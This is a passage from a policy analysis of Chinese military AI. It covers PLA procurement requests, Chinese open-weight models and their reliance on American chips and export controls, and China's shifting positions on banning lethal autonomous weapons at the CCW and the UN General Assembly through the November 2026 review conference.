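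### What the PLA asks for

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, intelligence and targeting. They found no requests for major weapons.

Many of the requests were for decision support systems, software that gathers data and proposes assessments or courses of action to a commander. Some of these systems would search news, social media and business data for signs of unrest or political tension. Others were tactical, such as a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. The targeting requests mostly concerned finding, identifying and tracking objects, the early steps of the kill chain. A few covered the last step, assessing the damage after a strike.

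PLA buyers repeatedly sought software for use at sea. They wanted it to recognize submarines from sonar data, combine reports from different sensors and predict water temperatures, which affect how sonar works. These priorities make sense for a navy that worries about American submarines, which are generally harder to detect than its own.

The evidence on space is weaker, although the CSET researchers give it nearly as much prominence. Several requests were for algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit or detect changes in it, which would help an attacker. But these requests were short, and it was often unclear whether they involved AI. The Chinese word 目标 can mean either a target for a weapon or an object under observation. The researchers found few requests to use AI for general tracking of objects in space.

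One of the more surprising requests was for an "intelligent deepfake system". It would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, store them in a library and use them to swap faces or create scenes with synthetic voices. Another buyer wanted four different models for detecting deepfakes. A third wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so the PLA's interest in manipulating opinion extends beyond foreign enemies. Many of the other requests were for mundane items such as number-plate readers, weather forecasts for ships and cameras for military bases.

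### What public notices can prove

A procurement request is better evidence of what the PLA wants than an essay in PLA Daily, because the buyer has usually set aside money for it. A contract award also identifies a supplier that agreed to do the work. But neither document shows that the supplier delivered, that the product worked, or that any unit now uses it. Wang and colleagues reviewed PLA journals and found little concrete use of AI outside logistics, and the procurement notices do not contradict that finding.

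The notices are also a skewed sample, because the PLA publishes them largely to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry and they leave out classified work. They probably overstate the share of military AI that comes from nontraditional vendors, and they certainly understate total spending. The absence of major weapons from the notices is weak evidence that the PLA is not seeking them, since it would be unlikely to advertise for a secret autonomous weapon.

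The researchers define "AI-related" broadly, including drones, virtual reality and data storage. They sorted the notices with keywords and an OpenAI language model, and people checked the cases where the two methods disagreed. They did not count how many requests fell into each category, so the reported emphasis on the sea depends on their judgment, which is hard to check because the original requests are no longer online.

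### Chinese models and American chips

Most Chinese laboratories publish their language models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. A PLA contractor can therefore adapt one instead of building its own, without the developer's help or knowledge. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026.

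The PLA appears to favour DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the six months to October 2025 for tools based on them. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, though it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown found.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, gives examples of the intended uses. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that would connect to DeepSeek and include "intelligent attack". Today's models can easily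 translate documents, but coordinating vehicles under fire is much harder, and the request does not show that anyone has done it.

These models often depend on American technology. DeepSeek and others used American-designed chips to train their models, and reportedly also trained them on the output of American models, a technique called distillation. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported in July that some Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

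The PLA also wants the chips themselves. McFaul and Bresnick refer to hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. The laboratory planned to use them with DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

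Records of actual purchases are better evidence. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the university bought two H200s, among Nvidia's most capable chips, for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) in October 2026. Its management school was the buyer, so a military purpose is uncertain. Earlier in the year, the university's cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each to adapt AI models. Another of its institutes rented at least 24 older A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, which is useful in designing aircraft and missiles. All these orders went to little-known Chinese suppliers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia as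 two likely routes by which restricted chips reach Chinese users.

The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on China's access to AI during 2026. In January the Trump administration began allowing some H200 exports to China case by case, though not to blacklisted buyers or military users. On 16 November it issued rules against remote access, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face additional licensing requirements. Some members of Congress also want to track the chips after sale.

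Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that continued sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. He has also said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. The procurement records show that some PLA buyers want them anyway. But many other requests specify Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick concede that they cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American chips.

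The better argument for export controls is that they may slow the companies that develop the models. No export regime is likely to stop a determined laboratory from obtaining 16 chips, enough to fill two servers. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and a purchase that large is harder to hide. If controls slow DeepSeek, they also slow the PLA contractors that rely on its models.

It is less certain how much export controls slow DeepSeek. Luong finds that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier with far less computing power than they would like. Controls also strengthen the case for Chinese alternatives, as they did after ZTE's near-collapse in 2018. But a commission that advises the US Congress judged in November 2026 that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trailed the best American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite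 US curbs* (2026). Controls probably delay the PLA's most demanding projects. They can do little about translation or document searches, because models for those tasks are already free to download.

### What the PLA has displayed

At the military parade of September 2025, the PLA showed robotic ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to accompany crewed jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade is good evidence that a vehicle exists, but spectators cannot judge its software, because an aircraft that needs constant remote control looks the same on a trailer as one that can fight on its own.

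In January 2026, state television reported a swarm test with one operator for more than 200 drones. Nobody can steer that many by hand, since a single round of instructions would take about 17 minutes at five seconds per drone. If the report is accurate, software must have done most of the flying and coordination, but it is still unclear whether the drones could choose targets.

The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, released in December 2025, called the country's recent buildup "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). It also said that China continued to invest in AI in 2024 for unmanned systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns (DefenseScoop, 2025). That investment could have produced anything from a working weapon to a failed prototype. The TB-001 drone is more clearly in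 use, since the Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan, but such flights do not require a drone that can select and attack targets by itself.

Zeng Yi of Norinco forecast that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025, but public evidence suggests that this has not happened in the PLA. Neither the parade nor the swarm test gives reason to revise Stokes's sceptical assessment of early 2024. The PLA could hide a few such weapons, or even a whole programme, but commonplace weapons would be much harder to hide because many units would have to store, maintain and train with them. The evidence better supports a boom in orders, with Norinco among the state companies that won the most AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024.

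## What China proposes for autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The PLA does not appear to have fielded many lethal autonomous weapons, so China could still accept limits on them without giving up much it already has. China has said since 2016 that it supports a treaty, but the ban it has described is so narrow that the PLA could build almost everything its theorists ask for.

### The CCW and the power to block

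Most of the diplomacy takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, each on one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). States choose which protocols to join. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be a sixth protocol, the first new one since 2003.

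A Group of Governmental Experts does the preparatory work. In 2023 the member states told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements are building blocks such as a definition and a rule on human control. Because the mandate leaves the type of instrument open, they could end up in a binding treaty or in voluntary guidelines. The group can only make recommendations, which the member states consider at their annual meetings or at a review conference, held about every five years.

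All these bodies work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty, the decision to start negotiating one, a sentence in a report or even a meeting's agenda. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a treaty without the states most likely to build autonomous weapons would achieve little. It also lets a state that dislikes a proposal stay silent if another state is willing to object.

### China's positions from 2016 to 2025

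In a paper for the CCW's review conference of December 2016, China backed a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons. Its model was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had used such lasers widely. China's position paper of April 2018 went further and listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. **Lethality:** it carries enough payload to kill.
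2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and injures regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what humans expected.

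China presented these as five features that such a weapon has, not as separate grounds for a ban, so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, also reads the definition as requiring all five.

At the expert group's session that April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners who followed the session reported that the delegation stressed the ban would cover only use. China could therefore have signed it and continued to develop, test and stockpile the weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had the same weakness. It banned the use of poison gas, but many states kept large stocks for decades afterwards. China's proposal was not unusual for the CCW, however,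 whose protocol on blinding lasers does not prohibit development either.

In December 2021 China addressed weapons development in a broader paper on military AI. Li Song, its disarmament ambassador, told the next review conference that countries, "especially great powers", should "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", the South China Morning Post reported. Li also opposed using AI to pursue "absolute military superiority", a phrase plainly aimed at the United States. His call for restraint was a political appeal and set no legal limit.

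In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into two classes. It proposed that states ban "unacceptable" systems, which have all five features from 2018, and regulate "acceptable" ones to ensure "appropriate" human involvement. Acceptable systems may have a high degree of autonomy but must stay under human control. According to the Lieber Institute's article, China kept the same threshold through the expert group's 2025 sessions.

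By then China was also saying that it was too early for a treaty. In 2024 it supported a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states had agreed on definitions and scope, and it repeated the point at the UN General Assembly in October 2025. States would therefore have to settle the hardest part of the negotiation before it began. That November, China (2025) submitted a working paper, mostly about landmines and the general state of the convention. In it, China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and asked for balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". It wanted the expert group to keep talking and to make substantive progress as soon as possible, but mentioned neither a ban nor a treaty on autonomous weapons.

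### Testing the definition on a drone

A hypothetical drone patrols an area for six hours and attacks any armoured vehicles it finds. Nobody approves the attacks, but an operator can recall the drone by radio.

| Feature | The drone | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries a warhead | Yes |
| Autonomy | Finds, chooses and attacks targets without approval | Arguably |
| Impossibility of termination | The operator can recall it | No |
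| Indiscriminate effect | Attacks only what it classifies as armoured vehicles | No |
| Evolution | Its software stays the same during the mission | No |

The drone falls outside China's proposed ban because it does not meet three of the criteria, and missing one would be enough. Yet it is close to what most people mean by a killer robot. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes the weapons under discussion in Geneva as those "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention", and the drone fits that description whether or not anyone can recall it.

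Suppose the enemy jams the drone's radio link, or the maker leaves the radio out to save money. Nobody can then stop the drone, but it is still not "unacceptable", because it attacks only armoured vehicles and does not learn. It is hard to call it "acceptable" either, because it is no longer under human control. China's two classes therefore leave out some weapons, including the kind that some PLA-linked scholars want for a war in which communications fail.

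If any one of the last three features were enough for a ban, states would have to give up weapons that nobody can stop, weapons that cannot tell targets apart and weapons that change themselves unpredictably. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a similar ban on systems whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, and for another on autonomous weapons that target people.

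### Is such a narrow ban useless?

In a 2019 report for CNAS, Gregory Allen called the 2018 definition "bizarrely narrow" and a ban based on it "both unnecessary and useless". He considered the proposal a "rhetorical gambit" that won China good publicity without making its own weapons development hypocritical.

The charge is strong, mainly because the fourth feature requires a weapon to be indiscriminate. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would outlaw nothing that is now lawful. Armies would also give up very little, because few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might learn to do something they had not intended.

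The best defence of China's position is that Allen wrote before the 2022 paper, and that a narrow ban is less of a problem if strict rules govern the weapons it leaves out. There are good reasons not to ban every autonomous weapon. Ship-borne missile defences, for example, shoot at missiles rather than people. The UN Secretary-General and many supporters of a treaty also want to ban some systems and regulate others. The protocol on blinding lasers shows that banning a weapon few armies depend on can still be worthwhile, because a ban is easier to agree on before armies depend on it.

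This defence depends on the second tier, for which China has specified almost no rules. The two-tier structure is sound, but China's version currently restricts almost nothing. China has not said what "appropriate" involvement requires. A useful rule might limit how long a weapon can search, where it can operate or what it can attack, or require that an operator be able to stop it within a given time. Without such limits, as the Lieber Institute's article points out, China's approach fits a human "on the loop" better than one who approves each strike. A treaty China has joined also requires it to review the legality of its new weapons, but China discloses very little about these reviews.

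### Votes at the General Assembly

Each autumn since 2023, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons. The full Assembly then votes on it in December. No state can veto these resolutions, but they are not binding.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | China's vote in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
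| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. China abstained in the First Committee, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and again in the General Assembly, according to Jiji Press' *国連、「AI兵器」で初の総会決議 議論加速へ、152カ国賛成* (2023). The next resolution set up two days of informal talks in New York, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists China among the 15 abstainers.

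China's preference for the CCW could explain that abstention, since the talks in New York created a second forum, but it explains China's abstention in 2025 less well. That year's resolution provided for no new talks and asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation", wording that Stop Killer Robots criticized as too modest in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. China seems to have objected to the prospect of negotiations as well as to the forum.

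The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records another vote on the same day in December 2025. A resolution on military AI in general, which only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China neither opposed it nor abstained. It is evidently more comfortable discussing broad principles than supporting a text that points towards a weapons treaty.

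China has still been more consistent in its votes than the United States, which voted for the 2023 resolution and against the one in 2025. In October 2026 the First Committee adopted a stronger draft, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. China was not among the opponents, which were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

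### The REAIM summits and nuclear weapons

The summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce voluntary declarations outside the UN. China endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed "blueprint for action" at the Seoul summit in 2024.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration. China and the United States both declined, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapons must "always remain under human control". Li also said China would advance military intelligentization while avoiding an arms race and keeping its policy transparent.

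Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, wrote that China refused because terms such as "responsible use" were vague and the declaration could entrench Western technological dominance. Jin added that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed to preserve room to develop and deploy it. This last reason is unusually frank for a paper under Party control, though the article is not a government statement. Jin's last reason also weakens the complaint about vagueness, because a vague declaration would leave China that room.

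China accepted a clearer commitment on nuclear weapons. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The promise was easy to make, since neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no means of verification. It also did not cover systems that shape the decision, such as AI that interprets warnings of an incoming attack.

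A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 went further by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems as a whole. Four of the five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) voted against it, but China did not.

### The agreed text and the conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026 by adopting a report that contained the elements, which required that no participating member state, including China, object. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records a summary of the text by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. According to his summary, the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that the law of armed conflict applies, and requires human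 control and judgment to ensure compliance with that law. It also requires that people be able to understand a weapon's expected effects, and it covers reducing risks throughout a weapon's life and holding people responsible.

Austria wanted a treaty and asked for a mandate to negotiate. It complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China spoke briefly and took neither side. It welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, and hoped that the review conference would agree on a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step.

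China had wanted agreement on definitions and scope before a treaty, so the states' new agreement on a description of the weapons was a fair test of that condition. In this statement, China did not say that conditions were riper or explain what was still missing.

The conference opened on 16 November. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported a proposal along these lines, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a detailed account by a newsletter writer who sympathizes with the treaty's supporters. The decisive bargaining took place behind closed doors and ran into the morning of Saturday 21 November:

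- By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
- On Friday and overnight, the majority gave up the guarantee of a protocol and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. the text still said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
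- By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The states therefore agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A mandate to "negotiate" would have committed them to bargaining over an agreement, though not to reaching one. "Elaborate" does not clearly commit them even to bargaining. They have not decided what legal force the instrument will have, and because the talks require consensus, any state can veto the result. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

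Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China. That is some evidence that China did not lead the effort to weaken the text, but it is not evidence that China tried to save it. China's acceptance of the result is weak evidence of its position, because every other state accepted it too.

### Concern, advantage or hedging

Some of China's concern is probably sincere. It has called for human control for years, and a Party that worries about whether its own officers will obey has reason to fear a weapon that nobody can stop. But if the danger were China's main concern, it would probably have specified what human control requires and pushed for a deadline, and it has done neither. Its concern may be real but limited to the extreme weapons covered by its own definition.

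Diplomatic advantage explains more of China's position. China can support a ban in principle, criticize the great powers for seeking superiority and let Russia and the United States cast the unpopular votes. It gives up little by doing so, because the ban it supports would stop no known PLA programme. However, China abstained on the resolutions of 2023 to 2025, which were non-binding and had the support of more than 150 countries. A state interested only in its image would have voted for them and won some easy praise.

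Hedging explains those abstentions and fits the rest of the record best. If China expects autonomous weapons to matter but does not yet know how good its own will be, it has reason to avoid both a commitment and an open refusal. A ban only on use, five conditions that a weapon must meet together, and a treaty only "when conditions are ripe" all keep its options open while the PLA buys and tests. The evidence is circumstantial, since no Chinese official has described the policy this way. China could also be sincerely concerned while hedging, because a government can fear a weapon and still want it if its rivals have it.

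China has not yet had to decide whether to accept a binding text, because Russia and the United States oppose one. If both countries dropped their objections before 2028, China would have to accept the text, block it or ask for more time. It would probably ask for more time if it is hedging, but would have little reason to if it is worried about autonomous weapons.
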